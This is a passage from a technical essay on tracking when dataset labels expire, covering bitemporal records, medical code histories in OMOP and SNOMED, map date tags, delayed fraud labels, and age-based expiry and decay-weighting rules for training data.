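| Label | Cropland | Built-up land | Orchard | Grassland |
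| Observation date | 12 June 2018 | 20 May 2024 | 12 June 2018 | 12 June 2018 |
| Recording time | 3 July 2018 | 27 May 2024 | 15 February 2022 | 15 February 2022 |
| Scheme version | Edition 1 | Edition 1 | Edition 2 | Edition 2 |
| Valid from | 12 June 2018 | 4 March 2021 | 12 June 2018 | 12 June 2018 |
| Valid until | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Only the object change ends the old label's valid period, on 3 March 2021. A scheme change or a rule change leaves that period as it was, because the plot is still cropland under edition 1. In those two cases, the old label is wrong only for someone who needs edition 2.

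Only the object change needs a new visit. For the other two, a clerk can assign the new label from the 2018 notes if they are detailed enough. If the surveyor had written only "cropland", nobody could apply the 50% threshold without another visit.

### Valid time and recording time

Database designers distinguish valid time, when a fact holds in the world, from transaction time, when the database stored the fact. They call a table that keeps both "bitemporal". For a label, transaction time is when the label was recorded.

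After the surveyor finds the houses, a bitemporal table has three rows for the plot:

| Label | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 12 June 2018 | Open | 3 July 2018 |
| Cropland | 12 June 2018 | 3 March 2021 | 27 May 2024 |
| Built-up land | 4 March 2021 | Open | 27 May 2024 |

Suppose the agency trained a classifier on 30 June 2023 with images from 2022, and an auditor later asks why it mistakes new houses for fields. The most recently recorded row that covers 2022 gives the agency's current belief about the plot in that year, which is "built-up land". The auditor then ignores every row recorded after 30 June 2023 to find what the agency believed when it trained the classifier. Only the first row is left, so the classifier learned from "cropland", a label that had been wrong for more than two years without anyone at the agency knowing.

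If the records held only valid dates, the auditor would see houses from March 2021 onwards, conclude that the training label was correct and blame the classifier. If they held only recording times, the houses would seem to date from May 2024, and a script would keep pairing the 2022 image with "cropland".

The method works only if the agency adds rows and never edits old ones. Typing an end date into the first row would erase the record of what the agency believed in 2023. Paramitha and colleagues needed the same kind of history to rebuild their software datasets as they were in earlier years.

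### Systems that already store dates

#### OMOP: dates for each code

The OMOP Common Data Model is a shared layout for health records that lets researchers run the same analysis on data from many hospitals. The research network behind it, OHDSI, requires a date for each clinical event. As Reich and Ostropolets explain in *Standardized Vocabularies*, a separate table lists the codes for these events, with a start date, an end date and a field for why each code became invalid. "D" means the code has no successor, "U" that another code replaced it, and "R" that its publisher reused it for something else. Codes still in use have the end date 31 December 2099.

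The dates matter because codes can be reused. *Important! Change in rule for CONCEPT records*, by Dymshyts, gives the example of the US billing code Q2041. Until the end of 2018 it stood for an injection of von Willebrand factor, a protein that helps blood to clot. From 1 January 2019 it stood for Yescarta, a cancer treatment. The code is on both the old list and the new one, so you need the date of the bill to tell which treatment the patient had.

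Dymshyts proposed two entries for the code, each with its own valid period. According to a later post in the same thread, after five years the change was in one company's local copy but not yet in the public tables.

Many of the dates are also placeholders. If nobody knows when a code came into force, OMOP's rules substitute the day it entered OMOP's own tables, or 1 January 1970 if that is unknown too. The first substitute puts a recording time in a column meant for valid time, and no other column marks the substitution. In the April 2021 tables, 63,966 of 96,924 ICD-10-CM codes (66%) start on 1 January 1970, according to the forum thread *ICD10CM start and end dates for retired and new concepts*. US clinics started using these codes only in 2015, but a program checking whether they were in force in 2010 would accept them.

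The version of the tables also matters, because OHDSI revises them every February and August. In a draft chapter for a new edition of the network's handbook, Ostropolets asks every institution to record which version it used to convert its data. The standard download contains only the current conversions between codes, so rebuilding an old conversion requires the old release.

#### SNOMED CT: rows that never change

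SNOMED CT, the list of codes for clinical details, comes closer to the append-only table. According to SNOMED International's *History Mechanism*, a published row never changes. To alter or retire a code, the editors add a row with the same identifier and a new effective time, the date of the release. One example code enters the list on 1 July 2007, changes twice in 2008 and becomes inactive on 1 January 2009. All four rows stay in the files. To find the code's status on 1 October 2008, a program takes the latest row dated on or before that day, the one from July 2008.

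A single date is nearly enough for these codes because each becomes valid when its publisher releases it. Land cover labels need both the date of the change and the date it was recorded, because a field becomes a housing estate whether or not anyone records it. If the editors change a code several times between releases, the files include only the last version.

SNOMED International's *Historical Association Reference Sets* describes links from retired codes to active ones. The type of link determines whether a program can convert an old label:

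| Link | Meaning | Converting an old label |
|---|---|---|
| Same as | The retired code duplicated another | A program can do it |
| Replaced by | One active code takes its place | A program can do it |
| Possibly equivalent to | The retired code was ambiguous, and each link gives one possible meaning | Someone must choose |
| Possibly replaced by | The code is outdated and has two or more candidates | Someone must choose |
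| Partially equivalent to | Two or more active codes together express the old meaning | A program can do it by assigning all of them |

These links are more informative than a plain conversion table because they show whether an old code should be replaced by one of several codes or by several codes together. Each link leads to a code that was active when the old one was retired. That code may have been retired since, so a program may have to follow several links.

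#### Maps: dates for each object

OpenStreetMap volunteers can tag a road or building with a start date and an end date, which are valid times. In *'Allowed data'* (2013), a mailing-list message, Nelson quotes another member's warning that a start date is when the feature came into existence, not when someone mapped it, and that filling it in automatically would produce junk. A feature's start date and the date it was mapped can be years apart, as with the roads that Bastani and Madden found missing from the map.

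OpenHistoricalMap, a companion project that maps the past, depends on these tags. The OpenHistoricalMap website has a time slider that shows only features whose dates fit the chosen day, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *start date*. The dates apply to the label, not the structure, so a museum in an older building starts on the day the museum was dedicated. One pair of dates isn't always enough. Nelson gives the example of a railway that its owners built, tore up, laid again and tore up again.

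#### Platform policies: dated editions

Open Terms Archive saves dated versions of policies, which let Schneider tie individual changes in Meta's rules to 7 January 2025. Besides the changes already described, the new text permits arguments for barring people from military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender, and drops a ban on claims that certain people are responsible for Covid-19.

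With an archive like this, a researcher can look up the rules in force on the date a moderator assigned a label. The match is imperfect because the archive doesn't include the moderators' private guidelines, and moderators may start to apply a new rule some days before or after its publication.

### Training on two editions at once

The simplest way to use dates in training is to select labels by them. A team mapping the land as it was in 2024 keeps the rows from the current edition whose valid period includes 2024. It can still use older labels by pairing them with images from the years when those labels were valid.

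Knowing the scheme version also makes it possible to train on labels from different editions together. Most programs that predict ICD codes from doctors' notes have a fixed list of outputs, one for each code, so a model built for the tenth revision has no output for a code from the ninth. Liu and Nguyen's model instead takes a note and the official description of a code as inputs and processes them separately. It then weights the words of the note by their relevance to the description and calculates the probability that the code applies. Because it needs only a description of each code, it can handle codes from either revision.

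Each training batch contained 32 notes from a single ICD revision. The model compared every note with 8,192 codes from that revision, some correct and the rest counted as wrong answers. Keeping the revisions apart matters because a note from 2009 has no ICD-10 labels. If its batch included ICD-10 codes, training would treat all of them as wrong, even one that accurately described the patient's illness.

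The notes came from MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records. Liu and Nguyen trained the model once on ICD-10 notes alone and once with ICD-9 notes added, and tested both versions on ICD-10 codes. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Micro F1 pools all the codes, while macro F1 gives every code equal weight.

| Codes tested | Measure | ICD-10 notes only | ICD-9 notes added |
|---|---|---|---|
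| 18,143 rare codes, each appearing fewer than 10 times | Micro F1 | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| 7,942 more frequent codes | Micro F1 | 57.5 | 58.0 |
| 7,942 more frequent codes | Macro F1 | 27.9 | 29.9 |
| All 26,085 codes | Micro F1 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| All 26,085 codes | Macro F1 | 10.2 | 11.2 |

The score on rare codes rose by 27% in relative terms, but only to 10.7, which is still very low. A model with 10.7% precision and 10.7% recall would get that score, and most of its suggestions would be wrong and it would miss most of the correct codes. The gain on frequent codes is small, and an earlier model, PLM-ICD, had a slightly higher micro F1 (58.5) but a much lower macro F1 (21.1).

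It isn't clear why the old labels helped. Liu and Nguyen cite an estimate that only 24.3% of ICD-9 codes have an exact match in ICD-10, and suggest that the model learned medical meanings that the two revisions share. But adding the ICD-9 notes also raised the number of training notes from about 89,000 to about 282,000. The study shows that old labels are better than no extra labels, but it doesn't show that they are as good as new ones, because it has no comparison with an equal number of extra ICD-10 notes.

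All the notes come from one American institution and use the US versions of the ICD. The two ICD-9 collections overlap in time and may include the same patients, which could inflate the scores on ICD-9 codes. Patient overlap matters less for ICD-10, where Liu and Nguyen found that only one of the 19,802 patients in the test set also appeared in the ICD-9 notes from the same collection. They used simple text-processing networks and did not report separate results for codes absent from training, such as those a yearly update would add.

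The method also depends on the description changing when the meaning does. After a rule change, a model given only the category's name can't distinguish the old labels from the new ones, so it would also need the full criteria.

### Adapting a model to a later period

Dates also let a team train on one period and adapt the model to the next. Liu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, built KARITA, which does this without labels for the later period. It first looks for later documents that differ from the training data, picking those that the model is unsure of, that look unusual to the model or that contain terms that were rare before. For each one, it retrieves the three most similar older documents and swaps some of their terms for synonyms from a medical or legal thesaurus or a language model. The model then trains further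 on these altered documents, which keep their old labels.

The table gives F1 scores on later documents, averaged over the documents.

| Collection | Older model, unchanged | After KARITA | Model trained on the later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes, 2008–2019 | 47.4 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| EU laws, 1958–2016 | 63.7 | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| Computer science abstracts, 1991–2025 | 43.4 | 62.6 | 75.0 |

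Four other ways of adapting the model gained at most 6 points, and several lowered the scores. These results provide little evidence about expired labels, because KARITA addresses changes in language by rewording old documents and leaves their labels unchanged. If a label had expired, KARITA would train the model on the same wrong answer in more modern vocabulary.

In the hospital study, Liu and colleagues converted the ICD-9 labels to ICD-10 with a standard mapping tool, then kept the 50 most frequent codes. Some of the older model's weakness on later notes may therefore come from the conversion.

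### Labels that arrive late

A label can also be missing because nobody knows it yet. A bank may learn weeks after a payment that it was fraudulent, so the latest payments have no labels when the bank evaluates its model. These labels are recorded later than the observation date, but they haven't expired.

Prati and de Faria calibrate the model's probabilities on the labels that have already arrived, then use them in place of the missing labels. Suppose a model has flagged 100 payments as fraud. Investigators have settled 60 and found that 45 were fraud, so precision on the settled cases is 75%. The other 40 each have a calibrated fraud probability of 60%, so they count for now as 24 frauds and 16 genuine payments. The estimated precision across all 100 is (45 + 24)/100, or 69%.

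When one of the 40 turns out to be genuine, the program removes its 0.6 of a fraud and 0.4 of a genuine payment and adds one genuine payment. It must remove exactly what it added, so it has to store the original probability. Recalculating the probability later with an updated calibration would leave an error in the total.

The estimate is only as good as the calibration, which can fail if the delay before a label arrives depends on what the label is. If customers report fraud within days but the bank waits two months before it counts a payment as genuine, the first labels to arrive will be mostly frauds, and fraud probabilities calibrated on them will be too high. In Prati and de Faria's experiments, the correction recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and F1.

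Delays are a particular problem for rare categories. If 1% of cases belong to a category, the latest 300 cases have a 5% chance of including none. If labels arrive 100 cases late, only 200 of the 300 have labels, and the chance of having no labelled example rises to 13%. The program then can't calculate recall for that category.

A bank may also change its definition of fraud after a payment but before an investigator labels it. The record then needs the payment date and the version of the definition that the investigator used.

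### Objections to dating labels

#### Nobody sees the valid period end

For object changes, an exact end date is often impossible to get, because nobody notifies a mapping agency when a field changes use and most changes don't come with a building permit. But a team can store the last day someone confirmed the old label and the first day someone saw the new state. Without the permit, the agency in the example would know only that the houses appeared between 12 June 2018 and 20 May 2024. It could use "cropland" for images from June 2018 and "built-up land" for images from late May 2024, and leave out those in between.

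An open end date should mean only that nobody has reported a change, not that the label is still correct, but many systems ignore the difference. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *OpenHistoricalMap/Tags/Key/end_date* warns that software treats a feature without an end date as if it still exists. OMOP's end date of 2099 has much the same effect.

Regular checks can narrow the gap. *Hello everyone*, a message to an OpenStreetMap mailing list, explains that the database can't record that someone looked at a feature and found it unchanged, so volunteers add a tag with the date of the check. StreetComplete, an app for volunteers, uses that date to ask again after six months whether a construction site is finished. Anyone using the labels still has to decide how much to trust one long after its last check.

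Scheme changes and written rule changes are easier to date, since publishers usually announce when a new edition takes effect.

#### Dates cost money

These fields are easy to fill in at labeling time, because a computer can store the recording time automatically, a digital photograph usually includes its own date, and one scheme version can apply to a whole batch. Reconstructing dates is harder years later, when the annotators have left and the old guidelines are gone. If a team can add only two fields, the observation date and the scheme version are the best choice, because they are the t and v that determine the correct label. Leaving the remaining fields empty is better than filling them with guesses, as the 1970 dates in OMOP show.

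Privacy can also rule out exact dates, but a rough date may be enough. Liu and colleagues used hospital notes that give a three-year range instead of the real date, and they could still divide the notes into periods. A range such as 2014 to 2016 would not show which side of the October 2015 code switch a note falls on, so the scheme version needs its own field.

#### A date does not supply the new label

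A date can show that an old label needs checking, but not what the label should be now. A replacement link sometimes gives the new label, but often it gives only candidates. For the heel pain code M72.2, dates identify the records from before October 2026, but someone still has to read the notes to choose among the six new codes. If the notes don't have enough detail to choose one, the new field should be marked "unknown".

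## When an old label should stop counting

Dates and scheme versions show which labels might have expired, but a team still has to decide what to do with them. An expiry rule sets in advance when a stored label loses some or all of its influence on training and testing. A rule based on age alone can drop old labels that are still right and keep recent ones that are now wrong.

In *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI*, Quaresmini and Primiero (2023) propose that a label should count as valid only for a limited time. They discuss software that classifies faces as male or female, a practice they oppose. A non-binary person has no correct label on a two-item list, and a transgender person's correct label can later become wrong. Under their proposal, a team sets a time frame that suits its dataset and task. When that time has passed since the last labelling, someone has to re-examine both the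 labels and the list of categories.

Quaresmini and Primiero also suggest estimating the probability that a label was correct at one date and is wrong at a later one. In their example, the software mislabels one of five men at first and three of the five later, so the error rate for men rises from 0.2 to 0.6. They would call the system reliable only if the rise stayed below a limit that the user chooses. They didn't build or test the proposal, and they give no method for choosing the time frame.

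### Four kinds of expiry rule

| Rule | How it works | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum age | The label stops counting after a fixed time | Object change at a steady, known rate | Ignores what has actually happened |
| Down-weighting | The label counts for less each year | Gradual changes that nobody records | Slow to react to a sudden change |
| Event | The label stops counting when a recorded event affects it | Scheme change and written rule change | Misses changes that nobody announces |
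| Check | The label keeps counting as long as someone confirms that the thing is unchanged | Object change | Can't detect a scheme change or a rule change |

Checks work well for land because they can show whether each place's label is still right. The UK rule that a parcel must keep its category for three years is a low-effort check of this kind. But a post's text stays the same when a platform rewrites its policy, so checking that the post is unchanged would miss a label that the new policy made wrong.

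An event rule can be limited to the labels that the event affects. When the October 2026 edition of the ICD split the heel pain code M72.2, a hospital had to suspend its M72.2 labels but not its labels for broken arms. Event rules can also handle changes in the labelled object if somebody records them, for instance in building permits or maps of burnt areas. They fail if moderators gradually start to read "harassment" more broadly, since no announcement triggers the rule. Down-weighting is a reasonable fallback in that case. More directly, the moderators can relabel a sample of old posts every few months without seeing the old labels.

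A check needs a record of when someone last confirmed the label. *STEAM* (2026) describes a training method that keeps one. A model labels drone images itself, and some of these labels become outdated as it learns. Each label has an age, which returns to zero if the model proposes the same label again. If the model proposes a different label with enough confidence, the new label replaces the old one. If its confidence is lower, the old label stays and keeps ageing, and the program removes labels that get too old. A mapping agency could keep its records the same way, so that a clear new image supporting a field's label resets the label's age but a cloudy one does not.

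### The chance that a label still holds

The right maximum age depends on how fast labels go wrong. If a fraction h of them expires each year, the chance that a label of age a still holds is

S(a) = (1 − h)^a.

If 2% of the labels that are still right become wrong each year, about 82% will be right after ten years (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). A team that wants at least a share s of its labels to be right can set the maximum age at ln(s)/ln(1 − h) years, where h is the yearly rate at which labels become wrong.

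| Labels expiring each year | Age at which 5% have expired |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 20.5 years |
| 0.5% | 10.2 years |
| 1% | 5.1 years |
| 2% | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 6 months |

The same formula can limit confidence in an old label. Suppose someone recorded a plot as cropland ten years ago and nobody has checked it since. Even if the record was certainly correct then, it supports at most 82% confidence that the plot is cropland today. If a classifier produced the label from a ten-year-old image with a calibrated confidence of 95%, that confidence falls to 0.95 × 0.82, or 78%. The true chance is slightly higher, because a few plots that the classifier wrongly labeled cropland will have become cropland since. A program that shows old labels to users could apply this discount automatically.

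The discount applies only to answers based on an old record or an old image. If a classifier trained on matching images and labels from 2014 identifies a field in an image from this year, its answer doesn't depend on whether the plot has changed since 2014, so the discount would make it underconfident.

The formula also assumes that the label was right at the start, that every label has the same chance of expiring in every year, and that no change reverses itself. A label's age runs from the last time someone saw the labeled thing, not from when the label was recorded. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns systems that assess risk, similarly uses a measure of freshness that falls steadily with the time since anyone last confirmed the ground truth.

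The least realistic of these assumptions is that every label is equally likely to become wrong. At 0.5% a year, the formula gives every label a 95% chance of still being right after ten years, but in the earlier example of 10,000 tiles, only 60% of the labels on the edges of towns were still right. Separate rates for town edges and open country would fix most of this error. No rate works for a field that alternates between groundnuts and millet, because its label becomes right again whenever the original crop returns.

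A policy revision doesn't make labels expire at a yearly rate either. Every label is valid until the day of the revision, when some of them expire at once. In the Xiaohongshu simulation, overall survival would drop from 100% to 80% in one day. A cap of 80% on every post would be wrong for every post, because the labels of exempted posts had all expired and the rest were still valid.

### Giving older labels less weight

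Down-weighting usually means exponential decay. The team chooses a half-life, H, and gives a label of age a the weight

w = 2^(−a/H).

With a half-life of three years, a new label has a weight of 1, a three-year-old label has a weight of 1/2 and a six-year-old label has a weight of 1/4. Training multiplies each example's log loss by its weight. The classifier's confidence in a label then settles at that label's share of the total weight among similar examples, instead of its share of the number of examples.

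Weighting each label by its chance of still being right would also make the weights decay exponentially, but much more slowly. If labels expire at 2% a year, the half-life would be 34 years. A half-life of three years corresponds to labels that expire at 21% a year.

Short half-lives make estimates less precise even if no label has expired. With 1,000 new labels a month and a half-life of three months, a weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of 8,700 labels, however many years of labels the team has stored. Ul Abrar, Michelusi and Larsson (2026), in *Distributed Optimization with Streaming Data*, prove a related result for a network of computers that learns from a stream of examples. They measure how far the network is from the best solution for the weighted data. With equal weights, the part of the error caused by the solution moving shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate,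 because each new example moves the solution less. With decay or a fixed window, new examples keep moving the solution, and in general some of that error remains.

#### Several half-lives, or one for each example

Examples may lose their value at different speeds, so Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, combined 16 decay rates, from slow to fast. A second, small neural network takes each training example as input and outputs its mixture of rates. Both networks train together, and the second is trained to make the main classifier accurate on a batch of examples newer than the training data.

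The experiment used 39 million photos from 2004 to 2014. The classifier predicted which of 712 regions of the world each photo came from. The researchers trained it on about 54 months of photos, tuned the weights on the next 6 months and tested it on the following 5 years.

| Method | Accuracy in test year 1 | Accuracy in test year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 45.9% | 41.0% |
| Best rival method | 47.2% | 43.3% |
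| Decay rates chosen for each photo | 49.1% | 47.2% |

One decay rate for all photos beat equal weights, a mixture of rates shared by all photos beat a single rate, and the full method, with a separate mixture for each photo, beat both. On five other datasets, the full method beat equal weights on later data by 2.7 to 3.6 points. But on the yearbook portraits it scored 82.78%, while another method scored 83.65%.

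Decay helped on the photos by giving less weight to those that look unlike recent ones. The place where someone took a photo never changes, so this result doesn't show that decay helps with expired labels. Choosing a decay rate for each example could in principle help after a rule change. If the newest examples follow the new rule, the second network could learn to reduce the weight of old ticket posts quickly while keeping the other posts. Jain and Shenoy didn't test this.

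In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) worked out when the simple weighting schemes are best, assuming that the data change through many small, random shifts. If the shifts are minor compared with the error from having few examples, equal weights are best. If the shifts dominate, the best scheme depends on how one period relates to the earlier ones. In one case it puts most of the weight on the latest period, and in another the weights decay exponentially with age. Both schemes also give every period a small equal share of the weight, which vanishes as the number of periods grows.

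They retrained the last layer of existing yearbook models with weights of this kind. The score of a model trained the ordinary way rose from 80.93% to 84.03%, and 10 of the 11 models improved. The ordinary model's score had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across three training runs, so its gain of 3.1 points is uncertain. They also didn't test retraining the last layer with equal weights, which might have produced some of the gain. In a second test, predicting how much share prices would vary the next day, their weights beat equal weights and a ten-week window but did about as well as plain exponential decay.

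A rule change is one large shift on a known date rather than many small random shifts. Jeong and colleagues intend their method for what remains after a team has dealt with predictable changes.

#### A test with simulated expiry

In *ANML*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) tested age weighting on a dataset of 178 wines of three kinds. ANML weights training examples by several signs of quality, including age. The researchers divided the examples into five periods and deliberately changed some labels, making older labels more likely to be wrong. They also corrupted 30% of the examples to imitate hostile contributors. The table gives the error rate, averaged over 30 trials.

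| Simulated expiry rate | Without age weighting | With age weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| 0.3 | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.4 | 19.8% | 20.2% |

Age weighting helped at only one of the five expiry rates, 0.3. It made almost no difference when no labels had expired, and it was slightly worse at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Zahn and colleagues present the result at 0.3 as a clear benefit at moderate expiry, and explain that at higher rates the wrong labels overwhelm every method. That doesn't explain the losses at 0.1 and 0.2, but chance might. In their main experiment, 100 trials left an uncertainty of about 1.3 points either way on an error rate of 12.4%. The 30 trials used here would leave more than 2 points, which is larger than the 1.8-point gain at 0.3.

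They also report that a second version of the method improved with age weighting at every rate from 0.1 up, but give the comparison only for 0.3, where its error fell from 15.0% to 13.3%. When they shifted the measurements of older wines and left the labels correct, age weighting made the results 0.1 to 1.2 points worse.

*ANML* also suggests half-lives for different subjects, from about 700 years for mathematics to 7 years for machine learning research and 1.4 years for news. These are plausible guesses that its experiments don't test.

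A team can choose its own half-life by trying several on past data. The trial has to run in time order, as Jain and Shenoy's did. Paramitha and colleagues warn that testing on a whole dataset in hindsight gives better results than a model would achieve in real use. The newer test labels must also follow the current rule, or the trial will favour a long half-life that preserves the old answers.

### A rule reversal, month by month

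Suppose moderators label 1,000 posts of one kind every month. For nine months the policy bans these posts, so the training set holds 9,000 "violation" labels. Then the company drops the ban, and moderators label all new posts of this kind "allowed". The classifier can't tell old posts from new ones, and the team retrains it every month.

With equal weights, the classifier changes its answer when the new labels outnumber the old, which takes nine months. With a half-life of H months, each group's total weight changes as time passes. After t months, the old labels have a total weight proportional to 2^(−t/H) × (1 − 2^(−9/H)), and the new ones have 1 − 2^(−t/H). The two are equal when

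t = H × log₂(2 − 2^(−9/H)).

For a half-life of three months, this is 3 × log₂(1.875), or about 2.7 months. The result is always less than the half-life, even with decades of old labels, as long as moderators keep labelling at the same pace.

An event rule removes the old labels on the day of the change, so the new answer replaces the old one as soon as there are new labels.

| Months after the change | Confidence in "allowed", equal weights | Three-month half-life | Event rule |
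|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% | 100% |
| 2 | 18% | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 53% | 100% |
| 6 | 40% | 77% | 100% |
| 9 | 50% | 89% | 100% |

Under equal weights and decay, the classifier removes allowed posts for months, at first with high confidence. The event rule instead leaves it with no labels for these posts on the first day, so moderators have to decide the first cases themselves. If 29 posts in a row are allowed, it is unlikely that 10% or more of such posts still break the rules, because a run like that would then have less than a 5% chance. At 1,000 labels a month, labeling 29 posts takes about a day.

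The example favors the event rule because the change affects every post in the group. Lamaakal's simulated revisions changed only 10.8% of labels on average, so a team that dropped all its labels after such a revision would discard about eight correct labels for every wrong one. An event rule therefore works best if moderators recorded which rule each post broke.

### Windows that set their own length

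Some methods choose the maximum age from the data. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) describes one for combining the votes of several unreliable labellers, such as simple programs or online workers. The method weighs the votes using each labeller's current accuracy, which it estimates from how often the labellers agree with one another. Making the window of past votes four times as long halves the random error in these estimates, but it also brings in votes from when the labellers were more or less accurate. The method compares estimates from windows of different lengths to decide how far back to go, without assuming in advance how fast accuracy changes.

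Methods of this kind assume that the newest labels are at least as trustworthy as the old ones. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when they are not. Loans can take years to default, and datasets usually label a loan "no default" until it does, so a recent loan's label is provisional.

Suppose 8% of the loans from every year default within seven years, and a quarter of those defaults happen in the first two. Then only 2% of two-year-old loans have defaulted so far. An automatic window compares this 2% with the 8% for older loans, treats the gap as a drop in risk and discards the older loans. Yin and colleagues prove that common window methods end up with only the youngest group once there are enough examples, even if nothing has changed. More data makes the error worse, because these methods keep the older loans only while the gap could be due to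 chance.

The correction divides each group's default rate by the share of defaults that should have appeared by its age. Here, 2% divided by 0.25 gives the correct 8%. In a replication on 1.4 million small-business loans and 3.9 million US civil court cases, this correction cut the error in classifiers' predicted rates by 73% in one dataset and 91% in the other. On mortgages, it cut the error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18% to 42% during the housing crisis of 2006 to 2012. The correction relies on the timing of defaults in older loans, so it can fail if new borrowers default earlier or later than past borrowers did.

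Provisional labels, like expired ones, can become wrong with time, but an expiry rule based on age removes the oldest labels, which are the complete ones. For this kind of data, a team needs a minimum age, or a correction like the one above, before it sets a maximum age.

### Old labels still carry information

Old labels can be useful even if they no longer fit the current list of categories. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) measured how much is lost by deleting them. One of its tests used photographs of living things. The first 50,000 were labeled with 123 broad groups, called orders in biology. The next 50,000 were labeled from a new list of 810 species, each belonging to one of those orders. The task was to name the species.

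| What the model trains on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New photos only, starting from scratch | 65.4% |
| New photos only, starting from the model trained on the old labels | 73.6% |
| New photos, and old photos with their old labels | 83.0% |
| The same, using the known link between species and orders | 84.3% |
| All photos labelled by species | 84.5% |

The old labels recovered almost all the accuracy that full relabelling would have given. The link between the lists helps because the model can guess a species for each old photo, and the old label rules out guesses from the wrong order. The same approach could work for medical codes. An old M72.2 label doesn't show which of the six new codes is right, but it rules out thousands of others. Liu and Nguyen's model, which learned from both ICD revisions, also gained from old labels without converting them.

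Lin and colleagues also compared two ways of spending the same annotation budget after a split. Labelling new photos under the new list worked better than relabelling the old ones, because it left the team with more labelled photos in total. They assume both cost the same per photo. Relabelling could be cheaper if annotators only had to choose among the species within a known order, but Lin and colleagues say most dataset makers start from scratch to avoid carrying over old mistakes.

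The benefit of an old label depends on the label still being true. It remains true when a category is split, since a lion is still a carnivore. In a street-scene dataset whose makers had merged some categories and split others, using the link between the old and new category lists gave no gain (31.04 against 31.05 on a 100-point scale). When a rule is completely reversed, the old label is wrong, and training on it does harm.

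When an old label should stop counting, a team should take it out of use without erasing it, because auditors may need it and the rule behind it may come back. Lamaakal tested a system that stores each version of a rule with the records it affects. When an earlier rule returned, the system reused the stored version, which took much less processing than retraining from the beginning.

### Translating, relabelling, down-weighting or asking a person

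| Response | What it needs | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the old label | A conversion with only one possible answer | Renamed or merged categories, or a rule that the editors have fully reversed |
| Relabel the example | The original input and someone to judge it | Splits and rewritten criteria, if errors are expensive |
| Down-weight the label | Its date | Slow changes that nobody records |
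| Refer new cases to a person | Staff to decide them | The period before there are enough new labels |

Translating old labels to fit the new rule takes the least work, where it is possible. In the reversal example, a script could change all 9,000 "violation" labels to "allowed" on the first day, if the moderators had recorded that each post broke only the deleted rule. The classifier would then have nine months of correct labels, a better result than any expiry rule would give. Labels can also be translated when a numerical threshold changes, if the records include the underlying number, as with payments or crop cover.

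#### What relabelling involves

Relabelling can take longer than expected, and the new labels can also become outdated. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes an effort to relabel ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. The team expected guidelines written in advance and trained annotators to be enough, but annotators kept finding awkward cases, and the team changed category names and definitions during the work. Annotators then had to go back over finished images with the final guidelines. Each new label should therefore be stored with the version of the guidelines in force when it was assigned.

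Language models can do some of the relabelling. The ImageNet team found that people and models together did better than either alone. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) tried to turn guidelines written for people into instructions for a language model. As the researchers revised the instructions, the model's F1 score rose from 0.36 to 0.58 under a strict comparison with the existing labels, and the process cost less than fine-tuning. That score is too low to use the model's labels without checking them, though newer models may do better.

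If a team can relabel only some examples, it matters which ones it chooses. Lamaakal simulated revisions that left the correct label of some records unclear, then allowed a few new annotations. With a single annotation, choosing the unclear record the model was least sure of gave an F1 score of 78.6. Choosing the record it was least sure of in the whole dataset gave 75.2, and choosing at random gave 72.4.

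That works if the team knows which records a revision affects. Otherwise, looking for uncertain predictions can miss expired labels, because the model may be confident about them. Random checks don't depend on the model's confidence. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) tested them on 1,374 cells from a slide of colon tissue, which a program sorted into tumour, muscle and other. Expert labels for a random 10% of the cells, about 137, were enough to keep the program's error close to the 10% target, although the mixture of cells changed as the expert moved across the slide. The test shows that random checks can cope with changing inputs, but it didn't cover a changing rule, because the meaning of "tumour" stayed the same.

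Human annotators also make mistakes. The 2,571 online workers in the image dataset that Mou and colleagues reanalysed labelled everyday pictures correctly 94.9% of the time on average. If fewer than 5% of a team's old labels have become wrong, relabelling with annotators like these could add as many errors as it removes.

#### Weighing the costs

A label that someone uses directly is worth checking if the chance that it has become wrong, multiplied by the harm from acting on a wrong label, is greater than the effort of checking.

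Suppose it costs $2 to check a plot against a recent image and $50 to act on a wrong label. Checking is worthwhile once the chance that the label has expired passes 4%. If 2% of labels expire each year, that takes two years, and at 0.25% a year it takes 16. If a mistake costs $500, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and at 2% a year a label needs checking after about ten weeks. A maximum age chosen this way differs between datasets, and even between two uses of the same label. The calculation assumes that a check always finds the right answer.

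The harm from outdated training labels is harder to estimate one label at a time because it comes from many labels that are wrong in the same way, so the team has to estimate it for the whole group. In the earlier example of ticket posts, reading the 900 old posts at 50 cents each would cost $450. Leaving them alone would mean at least 800 wrongly removed posts over 16 months.

The platform can use a similar comparison to decide when the filter should leave a case to a person. If a human review costs $2 and a wrongful removal costs $10, review is worth paying for when the chance of error is above 20%, so the platform would refer every post on which the filter's confidence is below 80%. This works only if the filter is calibrated on current labels. The filter trained on the old ticket labels is 90% confident about every ticket post, so it would refer none of them and be wrong about them all.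 After a rule change, the platform has to refer the affected posts, whatever the filter's confidence, until it has enough new labels to retrain.
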